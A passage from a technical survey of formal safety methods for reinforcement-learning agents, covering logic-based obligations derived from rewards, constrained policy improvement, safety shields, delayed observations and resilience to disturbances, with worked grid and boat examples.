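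A stochastic policy can do better than any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose the agent on the five-history tree has to get heads with a probability of at least 0.6. The only way to meet this without randomising is to take K1 and then K4, which is worth 6.8. If the agent chooses between that plan and K2 with equal probability, it gets heads with probability 0.6 and has an expected value of 7.15. But the guarantee now depends on the agent randomising this way. If we know only that the agent follows π6, the guaranteed probability of heads is still 0.5.

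Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also try a conditional rule, under which the drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint where somebody inspects its cargo. They choose a policy that avoids the playground, with a utility just below 120, over one that visits the checkpoint, with a utility below 40. The checkpoint policy does badly because it depends only on the drone's current cell. After the inspection, the drone cannot switch to the faster route past the playground, because it would have to act differently in cells it also crosses before the inspection. With a strategy that could depend on the past, visiting the checkpoint would be the better option.

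### A large model compiled from recordings

The cart-pole task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart, without running off the track. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used an MDP of this system with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and 5 possible results per action, for more than three million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart. For the seven formulas with listed times, checking whether the agent had an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds, and checking whether it had any strategy that guaranteed the formula took 47 to 63 seconds. Obligations were probably quicker to check because deleting the unused actions left fewer than 200,000 transitions.

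A program compiled the MDP from trajectories recorded while a random policy controlled the original system, rather than deriving it from the physics of the cart. The method comes from *DeepAveragers* (Shrestha, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which builds an MDP from a fixed set of recordings and solves it. It adds penalties where the recordings are sparse, to keep the solution from exploiting those parts of the model.

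In EAU these costs affect the agent's obligations, so an agent could be obligated to avoid a region merely because few recordings pass through it. Shrestha and colleagues also give conditions under which the solution's performance cannot fall below a certain level, but this limits the loss of reward, not the chance of an accident. The cart-pole test shows that the checker can handle a large model in under half a minute, but it checked the optimal policy for the compiled MDP, which may differ from the one a neural network would learn on the real system.

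### Improving a policy without breaking its obligation

Makarova and Abbas address the same problem as the drone experiment, finding the policy with the highest reward among those that meet a PCTL requirement. They consider only policies that take a single action in each state. Their algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method that changes a policy one state at a time. Suppose the requirement is to reach a target with probability at least λ. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the requirement and then visits each state in turn:

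1. It calculates the chance of reaching the target from every state under the current policy.
2. For each action available in the state, it calculates the chance of reaching the target if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
3. It discards actions for which this chance is below λ, unless the target is unreachable from the state anyway.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if this improves on the current one.

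The algorithm stops when no state changes. It evaluates an action by what the current policy would do next, much as an actualist would when deciding whether Procrastinate should accept. The obligations in EAU instead assume the best possible continuation.

Makarova and Abbas's theorem states that the algorithm ends with a policy that meets the requirement and is locally optimal, meaning that changing the action in any single state would not increase the reward without violating the requirement. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the policy still meets the requirement if every new action passes the test in step 3. That test applies λ in the state where the action changes, but the requirement concerns the starting state.

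Suppose λ is 0.5. Whatever the agent does, the starting state leads to s1 or to permanent failure, with probability 0.5 each. At s1, a safe action always leads to the target. A risky action leads there half the time and otherwise to a state with a high reward and no way out.

| Action at s1 | Chance of reaching the target from s1 | Chance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| risky | 0.5 | 0.25 |

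The risky action passes the test at s1, because 0.5 is not below λ. If it also brings more reward, the algorithm adopts it, and the policy no longer meets the requirement. The agent has no other action at the start that could correct this. The test can also be too strict, because it can reject a change in a rarely visited state even when the chance from the start would stay well above λ. Both faults disappear if the algorithm checks each proposed change from the starting state. The rest of the proof then works, because every accepted change increases the reward and there are only finitely many policies.

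The gap does not undermine the published experiments, because Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies against the requirement. On an MDP with four states, the algorithm found the best policy for both requirements they tried. On a robot grid with six states, where the policy had to reach a certain cell with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm got stuck at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. The initial policy, worth 14.64, differed from an optimal one in a single state. The algorithm visited another state first, made a change there that brought a smaller gain, and never made the change that would have made the initial policy optimal.

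Makarova and Abbas therefore add random exploration, in which the algorithm sometimes adopts an acceptable action even if it lowers the reward. In one run, the value fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before rising to the optimum of 168.42. But for this requirement, to reach a goal without entering a hazard, even the best exploration rate led to the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas knew the optimum because the grid was small enough to try every policy. On a large MDP, a designer could not tell whether the algorithm had found a good policy or only an acceptable one.

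### Bad rewards give bad obligations

EAU derives an agent's obligations from its rewards, so a badly chosen reward gives the agent bad obligations. For example, the drone's reward-optimal policy avoids the playground about 1% of the time, so by the definition the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75. It strategically ought to make sure that it probably flies over the children.

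Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can reply that they use "obligation" for whatever a reward implicitly commits an agent to, whether or not anyone would approve. They state these commitments in a logic so that designers can discover the unintended ones. For example, a designer who checks that a nurse robot ought to help its patients might find that it also ought, with probability at least 0.4, to speed away afterwards.

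Finding such surprises is difficult because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 obligations, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a tool that learns from a designer's ratings which obligations are interesting and then generates more of them. Four graduate students tried it on a small grid with a cliff. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the tool's suggestions 66 on average and random obligations 13. The result is promising, but the trial was very small. The tool also looks for obligations similar to those a designer already finds interesting, so it may miss a dangerous one that doesn't resemble them.

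In the drone experiment, the duty to avoid the playground comes instead from the designers, who treat it as non-negotiable whatever the reward. This is sensible, but it gives "obligation" a second meaning. The rewards stay the same, so by EAU's definition the drone still has no duty to avoid the playground, even though its new policy does so.

Makarova and Abbas try to reunite the two meanings by supposing two rewards, an explicit one that describes the agent's mission and an implicit one that makes the required behaviour optimal. An agent that fulfils its duty is then maximising the implicit reward, although nobody has written that reward down. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to write the implicit reward as a reward for individual states, because other researchers have proved this impossible for some requirements in a related logic. We would then have to assign values to whole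 histories, and we would need the requirement we started with to decide which histories deserve high values. They recognise this circularity and say that it seems to make the implicit reward unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea in stit logic that obligations come from values. If so, the formula itself is the duty, and the logic's ranking of histories plays no part in justifying it.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little object more generally to leaving norms implicit in rewards, because an agent that only maximises a reward cannot represent a conflict between norms or cite a norm to justify what it did. EAU partly answers this objection by making obligations explicit, at least to the designer. But since its obligations never conflict, it cannot describe the drone as having conflicting duties to the patients and the children.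 Only the duty that the reward favours counts as the drone's obligation.

### A small error in value

The strategic ought also depends on optimal policies, and training rarely produces an exactly optimal one. On the five-history tree with its original values, K2 is worth 7.5 and K1 is worth 7.0, so the optimal strategy takes K2, which guarantees B. If the agent overestimates K1 by slightly more than 0.5, it takes K1, then K3, and ends up on h1, where B is false. This error loses only 0.5 in value but lowers the probability of B from 1 to 0.

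An ordinary mistake about probability can have the same effect. If the agent thinks that K2's coin lands heads with probability p, it values K2 at 5 + 5p, which is less than 7 if p is below 0.4, so believing that a fair coin lands heads 39% of the time is enough. If the agent also overestimated the value of K4 by more than 0.2, it would take K4 at m′. B is true on both of K4's histories, so the agent would fulfil the obligation again, although it would earn the least on average.

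Results about approximate reinforcement learning mostly concern the loss of value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that an agent loses little value by mistaking a nearly optimal action for the best one. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) includes a bound on such losses. If an agent's estimates of state values are all within ε of the true optimal values, and it acts on them greedily, it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 18ε. No similar bound applies to a guarantee, because two actions of nearly equal value can lead to completely different histories.

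A guarantee still holds when errors are too small to change the agent's choices. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that an error of up to Λ in the scores can change the preferred action only where the gap between the best actions is at most 2Λ. The gap at m is 0.5, so the agent still takes K2 if its scores for K1 and K2 are each off by less than 0.25.

Designers who know that the errors are at most Λ could keep every action whose quality is within 2Λ of the best, not only the best one, and test the formula on the resulting strategy. If this more permissive strategy guarantees the formula, so does any policy that the errors could produce. With errors of up to 0.2, only K2 remains at m, and B is guaranteed. With errors of up to 0.3, all four choices remain, giving π3, which guarantees none of the letters.

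Obligations could instead depend on what the agent believes, as in the logic of *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021). An agent that believes the fair coin lands heads 39% of the time would then be right to take K1. This may be a fair way to judge the agent, but it does not help a designer who needs B to be true.

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed letting obligations refer to a particular policy, so that an obligation could belong to a plan the agent has adopted. They expected this to be easy to add to the checker, though its consequences for the logic would need more thought. The checker would skip value iteration, keep only the actions the trained policy takes, and test the formula on the resulting chain. This would establish what the trained policy guarantees in the model, even if the policy is not optimal, but not that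 the agent ought to follow it. Designers would have to repeat the check whenever further training changed the policy.

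## The view that unsafe histories should be blocked from outside

Designers can avoid repeating such checks by adding a separate component, called a shield, that blocks unsafe actions no matter which policy proposes them. It works like the railway's automatic brakes, which stop a train even if its driver ignores a red signal.

A shield removes the unsafe histories that a safe strategy alone leaves in the tree, so safety becomes unavoidable for as long as the shield works. Actualists and possibilists no longer disagree on this point, because the agent cannot commit the lapse that actualists wanted to take into account.

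Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from earlier work on software to learning agents. These agents explore by trial and error, so they can do harm long before they have learned anything useful. A shield protects people both during and after training. Designers need to model only the part of the world that matters for safety and don't have to analyse the learning algorithm, which may be very complicated. For example, a self-driving car's shield could enforce speed limits and red lights while the car learns from rewards how to drive quickly and smoothly.

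A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

### How to compute a shield

If a car is heading for a cliff, a shield has to intervene before the car reaches the edge, because braking takes time. It has to keep the car out of every situation in which the car might no longer be able to stop. Finding these situations is the main part of the computation.

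Suppose a robot boat moves on a small grid and must never go over a waterfall:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
| River | r1 | r2 | r3 | waterfall |

The boat can steer up, down, left or right. In calm water it goes where it steers, or stays where it is if it steers into the edge of the grid. In the river, only steering up has any effect, and otherwise the current carries the boat one cell to the right. Steering up always works in r1 but may fail in r2 and r3, in which case the boat drifts right.

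We can compute the shield in four steps:

1. Mark the waterfall as lost.
2. Mark a cell as lost if every action there might take the boat to a lost cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more cells.
4. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that cannot take the boat to a lost cell.

In the first round we mark r3, because even steering up might fail there and send the boat over the waterfall. In the second round we mark r2, because the boat might drift from there to r3. We don't mark r1, where steering up always works, or c4, where the boat can simply stay in calm water. The shield therefore allows these actions:

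| Cell | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| c1 | all four |
| c2, c3, c4 | up, left, right |
| r1 | up |

The shield stops the boat from entering r2, although r2 is two cells from the waterfall and the boat would often escape.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe this computation as solving a game in which the environment decides the outcome of every uncertain event. The cells we never mark as lost form the agent's winning region. The method uses only a list of what can happen, without probabilities.

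Some requirements depend on the past, so the game also has to record the relevant part of it. In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing a valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds, so the game has to record how recently it moved. The whole game has 602 states.

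The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which six litres might flow in and none flow out, so a tank holding 94 litres could fill up. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres, because three might flow out before the valve can open again.

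### The most permissive safe strategy

A shield is a strategy that usually permits several actions. It is safe because the actions it allows never lead to a lost cell. It also always leaves the agent at least one action, since we would have marked a cell with no safe action as lost.

The shield is also the most permissive safe strategy, meaning that it admits every history that any safe strategy admits. Suppose a strategy permits the boat to enter r2. Whatever the boat does there, the current might take it to r3 and then over the waterfall, so the strategy does not guarantee safety. The same argument applies to every lost cell. So at any moment the agent can reach by following a safe strategy, that strategy permits only actions that the shield also permits.

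In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) states that any safety game with a winning strategy has exactly one most permissive winning strategy. This strategy depends only on the game's current state, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

The shield's guarantee holds for any policy confined to it, however the policy was produced and however well it performs, because the policy can only produce histories that the shield allows. A policy that is already safe is unaffected, because the shield never has to correct it. Cano Córdoba proves that a shield built from the most permissive strategy interferes with each agent no more than any other correct shield.

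The shield's guarantee depends on a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation of the requirement, whatever the agent did next. The shield may block harmless actions if the real river is gentler than the modeled one, and the guarantee no longer applies if the river is rougher.

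Safety properties have a most permissive strategy for a more general reason. Suppose we combine all the safe strategies, permitting an action whenever some safe strategy could have led to the same past and would permit that action next. The agent may then switch between strategies, but every finite part of its history is also part of a history that some safe strategy admits, so it contains no violation. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so the whole history is safe too. This argument fails for requirements without a deadline and for limits on probability.

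### Rules without a deadline

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which restrict the states that may come next based on the full history so far. A guard enforces a rule if every history it allows complies with the rule, and enforces it perfectly if it also allows every history that complies. Guards are more powerful than shields in one respect, because they can block any transition in the model, while shields can block only the agent's actions.

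They prove that guards can perfectly enforce safety rules but not, in general, liveness rules. In their example, a system starts in a state where p is false. At each step, it can stay there or move permanently to a state where p is true. The rule is that p must eventually be true. A guard that forces the system to move immediately enforces the rule but blocks histories that would have obeyed it a little later. A guard that always lets the system wait also lets it wait forever. No guard can block only the history in which the system waits forever, because at every finite stage that history looks the same as one that will obey the rule. Unlimited foresight does not help, since the guard is already allowed to use the entire model.

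Cano Córdoba reaches the same conclusion about shields using the example of an agent that can press a or b at each step and must press a at least once. A correct shield has to force a at some step, because otherwise an agent that always pressed b would break the rule. That shield would also interfere with an agent that was going to obey the rule by pressing a at the next step. A shield that waited longer would avoid this, but there is no correct shield that waits the longest.

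People usually fix this by imposing a deadline, which turns the liveness rule into a safety rule. Professor Procrastinate's publisher could install a device that stops him from doing anything except writing the review once he has just enough time left to finish it. This ensures that he writes the review, but it also rules out histories in which he would have written it later without being forced.

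Alechina and colleagues state that a guard can enforce liveness rules by looking a certain number of steps ahead, but their formula counts the steps from the present, so the deadline moves as time passes. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger by way of a waiting room, where it may stay for any number of steps. The charger is two steps from the start, so by their method the guard looks two steps ahead. From the waiting room, the robot can always wait one more step and still reach the charger within two. The guard therefore lets it wait every time, and the robot may never charge. Counting the two steps from the start solves the problem because it keeps the deadline fixed.

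Safety rules can also require a guard to look several steps ahead. In another of their examples, a system can take either of two paths, one of which leads to a violation after three steps with no way to turn off. A guard that looks only two steps ahead lets the system onto this path, where it eventually has no permissible next state. For simple safety rules, designers can avoid this by computing the list of lost states in advance, so the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. But no guard can help a system that starts in a lost state. If the boat starts in r3, for example, a shield can only direct it to steer up.

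### When some risk is acceptable

Classical shields block every action that might lead to a lost state, however small the chance. In a windy or crowded environment, this may leave the agent with very few safe actions, or none, so researchers have also built shields that tolerate some risk.

Tempest is one tool for computing shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) extend it so that programmers can use it from Python with standard reinforcement-learning software. They report that researchers have studied the theory of shielding extensively but seldom apply it. Few shielding tools work with ordinary training software, and many people in reinforcement learning lack the skills to build a model. Their extension addresses the first problem. For the second, they provide a set of small grid worlds with automatically generated models, but somebody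 still has to write the model for any other environment.

Tempest gives each action a risk, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The user sets a threshold, and the shield allows the actions whose risk is at or below it. If there are none, the shield allows only the least risky actions.

Suppose steering up fails 10% of the time in r2 and r3. Entering r3 then carries a 0.1 risk of going over the waterfall. Entering r2 carries a risk of only 0.01, because steering would have to fail twice in a row. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets the boat enter r2 but not r3.

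But the boat may enter r2 repeatedly. After a hundred visits, as after the drone's hundred deliveries, an accident is more likely than not, even though the shield approved every action. The shield calculates an action's risk by assuming the best possible continuation, as possibilists do, but it does not make the agent follow that continuation. A classical shield avoids this problem because it also restricts the agent to safe actions at every later step.

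Some shields allow an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is at least a fraction λ of the best chance available. Cano Córdoba shows that even when λ is arbitrarily close to 1, the shielded agent's overall chance of staying safe can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, a risky action usually returns the agent to where it started, so the agent can repeat the action until the agent fails.

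A shield could instead track the risk the agent has already taken. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure in every MDP and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their counterexample, chance sends a boat into one of two pools, each with probability 0.5. In either pool, the boat can stay put or go over a waterfall. The probability of going over must be at most 0.5.

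| Policy | In the left pool | In the right pool | Probability of going over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes over | stays | 0.5 |
| 2 | stays | goes over | 0.5 |
| 3 | goes over | goes over | 1 |

Policies 1 and 2 meet the requirement, so a shield that permits both must let the boat go over in either pool. It then also permits policy 3, which always goes over. The limit applies to the whole tree, but the shield observes only one path through it. When the boat is in the left pool, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one.

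Heck and colleagues therefore consider shields that make different assumptions about the unobserved parts of the tree. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about them and enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows. An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in the experiments, but its guarantee is weaker. A third kind chooses where to allow risk. In the example, it might let the boat go over in the left pool and never in the right, which is safe but interferes with policy 2. Heck and colleagues build this third kind step by step from records of what agents have done. These shields always enforce the limit and allow more actions as the records grow, though they may need a great many records.

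### When observations arrive late

Sensing and computation take time, so a shield's information about the current state can be out of date. By the time a car reacts to a pedestrian, the pedestrian has moved. Cano Córdoba studies shields whose observations arrive a fixed number of steps late. Such a shield may allow an action only if that action is safe in every state the agent might now be in. Likewise, the blind agent with the light switch needed one action that would work whether the light was on or off.

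When observations are delayed, a shield can locate the agent much more precisely if it remembers the agent's recent actions. Suppose the boat's observations arrive one step late and the latest one puts it in c1. Without a record of what the boat did next, the shield must allow for the boat being in c1, c2 or r1, and steering up is the only action that is safe in all three. A record would let the shield work out exactly where the boat is, because each action has only one possible result in the part of the grid where the shield keeps the boat. But in most environments other agents also move, and their recent moves remain unknown.

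Cano Córdoba measured the tradeoff in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, partly at random. The shield had to prevent any collision with the child. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The post-shield in the table replaces unsafe actions with ones expected to keep the robot as many steps as possible from danger.

| Delay in steps | Treasures, pre-shield | Interventions, pre-shield | Treasures, post-shield | Interventions, post-shield |
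|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 117.4 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 150.4 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 160.1 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 182.2 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot behind the pre-shield collected about 40% fewer treasures. The guarantee was as strong as before, but fewer histories were compatible with it because the robot had to stay further from where it had last observed the child. If the delay is long enough, there may be no safe strategy.

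Cano Córdoba also tested these shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on a car approaching a junction that another car might enter. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The shields prevented every collision, although they often braked for moves the other car might have made but didn't. The car occasionally entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded off positions and speeds. This caused no violations in the tests, but safety in those states depended on luck or on the caution built into the rest of the model.

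### What happens when the shield is removed

Running a shield takes computing power, so designers may want to switch it off after training. An agent that never acted unsafely in training may seem to have learned to be safe. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested whether such an agent had in the experiment with unfamiliar grids.

The experiment used 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each grid had ten walls, ten coins worth 5 points each, ten pits worth −10 points each, and a goal worth 10 points. Reaching a pit or the goal ended the run. The agent's duty was to avoid all the coins with a probability greater than 0.75. This odd duty conflicts with the rewards by design, so the policy that earns the most points is not the one that best fulfils the duty.

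The agent started in the bottom left corner with a random policy and arbitrary guesses about the reward in each cell. It explored for up to 100 steps per run, mostly following its policy but sometimes acting at random. After each run, the program used the rewards the agent had found to correct the guesses, then adjusted the policy. A shield blocked any action that would violate the duty.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared two ways of adjusting the policy behind this shield. The first was the alternating gradient, which improves the policy's own chance of fulfilling the duty whenever that chance is too low. The second used only the estimated reward. They then calculated each policy's chance of fulfilling the duty without the shield.

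This probability averaged below 0.2 for the policies trained on reward alone, although the agents had never taken a forbidden action in training. The average reward was close to zero. With the alternating gradient, the probability rose during training but levelled off below the threshold (0.75 in the paper's text, 0.70 in a caption).

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the poor result for reward alone occurred for certain initial estimates of the rewards. This makes sense, because an agent that cannot visit a coin keeps its initial estimate of the coin's value. If the estimate is high, training pushes the policy towards the coin but the shield blocks it, so the estimate is never tested. If the estimate is low, the policy may avoid the coin even without the shield. The grids were small and the study tested only one duty, so the figure of 0.2 may not carry over to other tasks. But the cause is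 more general, since training behind a shield gives the agent no experience of what the shield prevents.

Alshiekh and colleagues warned in 2017 that a post-shield, which replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones, has to stay on after training. Designers have to decide how to score the unsafe action the agent originally chose. If they punish the agent for it, the agent may learn to avoid it, but the final policy isn't guaranteed to. If they give the agent the reward for the replacement action, unsafe choices may even become part of the best policy. For example, an agent could learn to keep driving at the edge of a cliff because the shield always brakes.

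The shield therefore provided the guarantee during training. It gave the agents' initial random policies the same protection as their trained ones, so the protection was not evidence that the agents had learned anything about their duty. Because the duty is a limit on probability, even the shield's guarantee depends on how the shield adds up risks over a whole run, as the boat that keeps returning to r2 shows.

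Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that designers could remove the shield if they trained the agent with the alternating gradient. But in their results, the average policy still fell short of the threshold. Designers would have to check each policy before removing its shield, and again after any further training, although the shield was supposed to make these checks unnecessary. Pranger and Könighofer mention a compromise from other researchers, who verify the neural network directly and switch on the shield only in regions where they have found the network unsafe.

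## What remains guaranteed after the agent departs from its strategy

If no shield is running, an agent can depart from a strategy proved safe, and the proof does not cover what happens next. On the five-history tree, for example, π2 no longer guarantees B once the agent has taken K1 by mistake.

The strategy π5 also guarantees B from m, and this guarantee still holds after the same mistake. The agent then takes K4 at m′, and B is true on both h2 and h3.

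Computer scientists have studied how many times an agent can mistakenly depart from its strategy before the guarantee fails. Deontic logicians have asked what an agent ought to do once it has broken a rule.

### Counting departures

We can extend the definition of admitted histories to allow a limited number of departures:

Adm_k(s, m) = { h in H(m) : h lies outside s(m′) for at most k moments m′ on h with m′ = m or m′ later than m }

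With k = 0, this is the original set Adm(s, m). As k increases, the set grows and the strategy guarantees less. The breaking point of s for a statement A is the smallest k for which A is false on some history in the set. For B, the breaking point of π2 is 1. The breaking point of π5 is 2, because the agent reaches h1 only by taking K1 and then K3, both of which depart from π5.

Limiting the number of departures lets us still tell safer strategies from less safe ones, although somebody has to choose the limit.

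An agent that can violate a safety property can do so with finitely many departures from its strategy, because the violation is complete after finitely many steps and the agent can follow its strategy from then on. Violating a liveness property may take infinitely many departures. For example, an agent that keeps trying a door until it opens fails only if something stops it every time.

### From small disturbances to few disturbances

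In *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis*, Majumdar, Render and Tabuada (2011) objected that ordinary verification cannot distinguish a catastrophe from a small deviation. They wanted software to degrade gracefully, like well-designed controllers for physical systems. Their method defines a distance between states and assumes only that a disturbance moves the system at most γ from where it should have gone. For a system that has to reach a target, the method finds a strategy that still gets within σγ of it despite disturbances, with σ as small as possible. Strategies from classical methods may have no useful bound, so a small disturbance could leave the system far from the target.

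In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), Grover, Zubia and colleagues credit Eric Dallal, Daniel Neider and Paulo Tabuada with the idea of strategies that withstand occasional disturbances the model does not predict. The three introduced it in 2016 for safety games. In 2020, Neider, Alexander Weinert and Martin Zimmermann extended it to a wider class of requirements that includes liveness, and showed that finding the most resilient strategy takes only polynomially more computation than solving the ordinary game.

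In this work, a disturbance is anything that replaces the agent's decision at a step, such as a gust of wind or a faulty motor. We can treat the agent's own departures the same way by counting every action the strategy forbids as a possible disturbance.

We can apply the count to the boat near the waterfall. Suppose now that steering up always works in the river unless there is a disturbance. A disturbance pushes the boat down one cell in calm water and one cell to the right in the river. The boat's strategy is to steer up in the river and left in calm water. The table gives the breaking point from each cell:

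| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| River | 3 | 2 | 1 | waterfall |

The earlier shield let the boat wait in any calm cell, including c4, because its model had no disturbances in calm cells. But a single push from c4 sends the boat over the waterfall, while from c1 it takes four pushes.

From c1, the boat can survive any number of disturbances if they come one at a time, because it gets back to calm water after each push. The breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that can cause a failure, and here it is four, when they come in a row. Majumdar and colleagues designed controllers for the more favourable case, in which errors never stop but are far enough apart for the system to recover.

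### When the outcome also depends on chance

Earlier researchers used models without probabilities. Grover and colleagues study MDPs and games with chance, where the requirement is a threshold, such as reaching a goal with probability above 0.4. In their model, an adversary decides when to disturb the agent and breaks the strategy by bringing that probability down to 0.4 or less.

They count the disturbances in two ways:

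- **The expected breaking point** is the lowest average number of disturbances per run with which an adversary can break the strategy.
- **The worst-case breaking point** is the smallest k such that an adversary who never disturbs a run more than k times can break it.

They define the number that breaks a strategy because there may be no largest number it withstands. For example, a strategy might withstand every average below 2.5 but fail at 2.5.

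In their example, the agent has to reach the goal with probability above 0.4. The worst-case breaking point is 2 and the expected one is 1.1. The following probabilities give the same breaking points. The agent starts in s0 and always reaches the goal if nothing disturbs it. A disturbance in s0 leads to failure or to a second state, s1, with probability 0.5 each. From s1, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9, or 0.4 if there is another disturbance.

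| What the adversary does | Chance of reaching the goal | Average disturbances | Most in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always disturbs s0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| always disturbs s0, and s1 on 20% of visits | 0.40 | 1.1 | 2 |
| always disturbs both | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2 |
| disturbs both, but only in 75% of runs | 0.40 | 1.125 | 2 |

One disturbance per run leaves the chance at 0.45, which still meets the requirement, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. On average, though, the adversary needs only 1.1 disturbances per run. It disturbs s0 in every run, which takes one disturbance. Half of the runs then reach s1, where it disturbs a fifth of the time, adding 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the average. The last row of the table shows a different plan, in which the adversary leaves some runs undisturbed but needs slightly more disturbances on average.

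In other models, the adversary needs the fewest disturbances on average if it leaves some runs alone. If one disturbance always caused failure, the adversary could break the same requirement by disturbing 60% of runs once each. The expected breaking point would be 0.6, and the worst-case one would be 1. An expected breaking point is therefore an average over many runs, and Grover and colleagues warn that it may hide rare cases in which a few disturbances are enough.

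Sometimes no finite number of disturbances is enough to keep an agent from its goal. Suppose a robot walks from a hall to a doorway and then through the door to its goal, and a disturbance in the doorway sends it back to the hall. To keep the robot from its goal forever, the adversary has to disturb it at every second step. For such cases, Grover and colleagues measure the frequency of disturbances instead of their number. If the robot has to reach the goal with probability above 0.4, the adversary must hold it back in 60% of runs, so the expected frequency is 0.3 and the worst-case frequency is 0.5.

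### Which breaking points can be computed

To find the worst-case breaking point of a given strategy, we can calculate the highest chance of failure the adversary can cause with no disturbances, then one, then two, and so on. Each calculation uses the results of the one before, because a disturbance leaves the agent in a new state with one fewer disturbance to come. In the example, the chance of failure from s0 is 0 with no disturbances, 0.55 with one, and 0.8 with two. The strategy breaks when this chance reaches 0.6, so it breaks at two disturbances.

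The difficulty depends on whether we already have a strategy or want the most resilient one. The results for given strategies assume that they take a single action in each state:

| Task | Expected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disturbances that breaks a given strategy | polynomial time | polynomial in the size of the model and the number of disturbances; PSPACE in general |
| Frequency that breaks a given strategy | polynomial time | polynomial time |
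| Most resilient strategy, by number | as hard as solving stochastic shortest-path games | PSPACE |
| Most resilient strategy, by frequency | as hard as solving stochastic shortest-path games | NP |

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. Current algorithms for stochastic shortest-path games only approach the exact answer.

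Designers with a trained policy and an explicit model can therefore compute the policy's expected breaking point efficiently, and can do the same for its worst-case breaking point if that is small. Finding a more resilient policy is harder. In the worst case, the best policy may have to remember how many disturbances have already happened, but a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this.

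Grover and colleagues weight all disturbances equally. This is simple, but it treats a daily sensor glitch the same as an engine failure that happens once in ten years. They say their framework could weight disturbances differently, but they leave this for later work.

### Trembling hands

One could also give errors a small probability. Game theorists call this a trembling hand, and other researchers have applied the idea to planning.

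Suppose an agent on the five-history tree slips with probability ε at each moment and makes the other choice. Under π2, B is false if the agent slips at m but not at m′, so B has probability 1 − ε + ε². Under π5, B is false only if the agent slips twice, so B has probability 1 − ε². If ε is 0.01, these probabilities are 0.9901 and 0.9999. A strategy with a breaking point of k fails only after at least k slips. If slips are independent and rare, its chance of failure over a short run is therefore roughly proportional to ε^k or smaller. Over a long run, however, many slips are likely. An agent that slips 1% of the time will almost certainly slip at least twice in a thousand steps.

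Grover and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on models that assign a probability to each error. Those probabilities may be hard to estimate accurately, and averaging over errors can hide a decision where a single error would be disastrous. The researchers also reject the opposite extreme, which treats the environment as fully hostile, because it rules out efficient routes that would be dangerous only after an implausible run of bad luck.

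The first reason is especially strong for learned policies. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state and that action is wrong, it repeats the error on every visit. Its errors are then not independent, and ε^k may greatly understate the risk. A breaking point requires no independence assumption, but it does not measure how likely the departures are.

### Duties that depend on a violation

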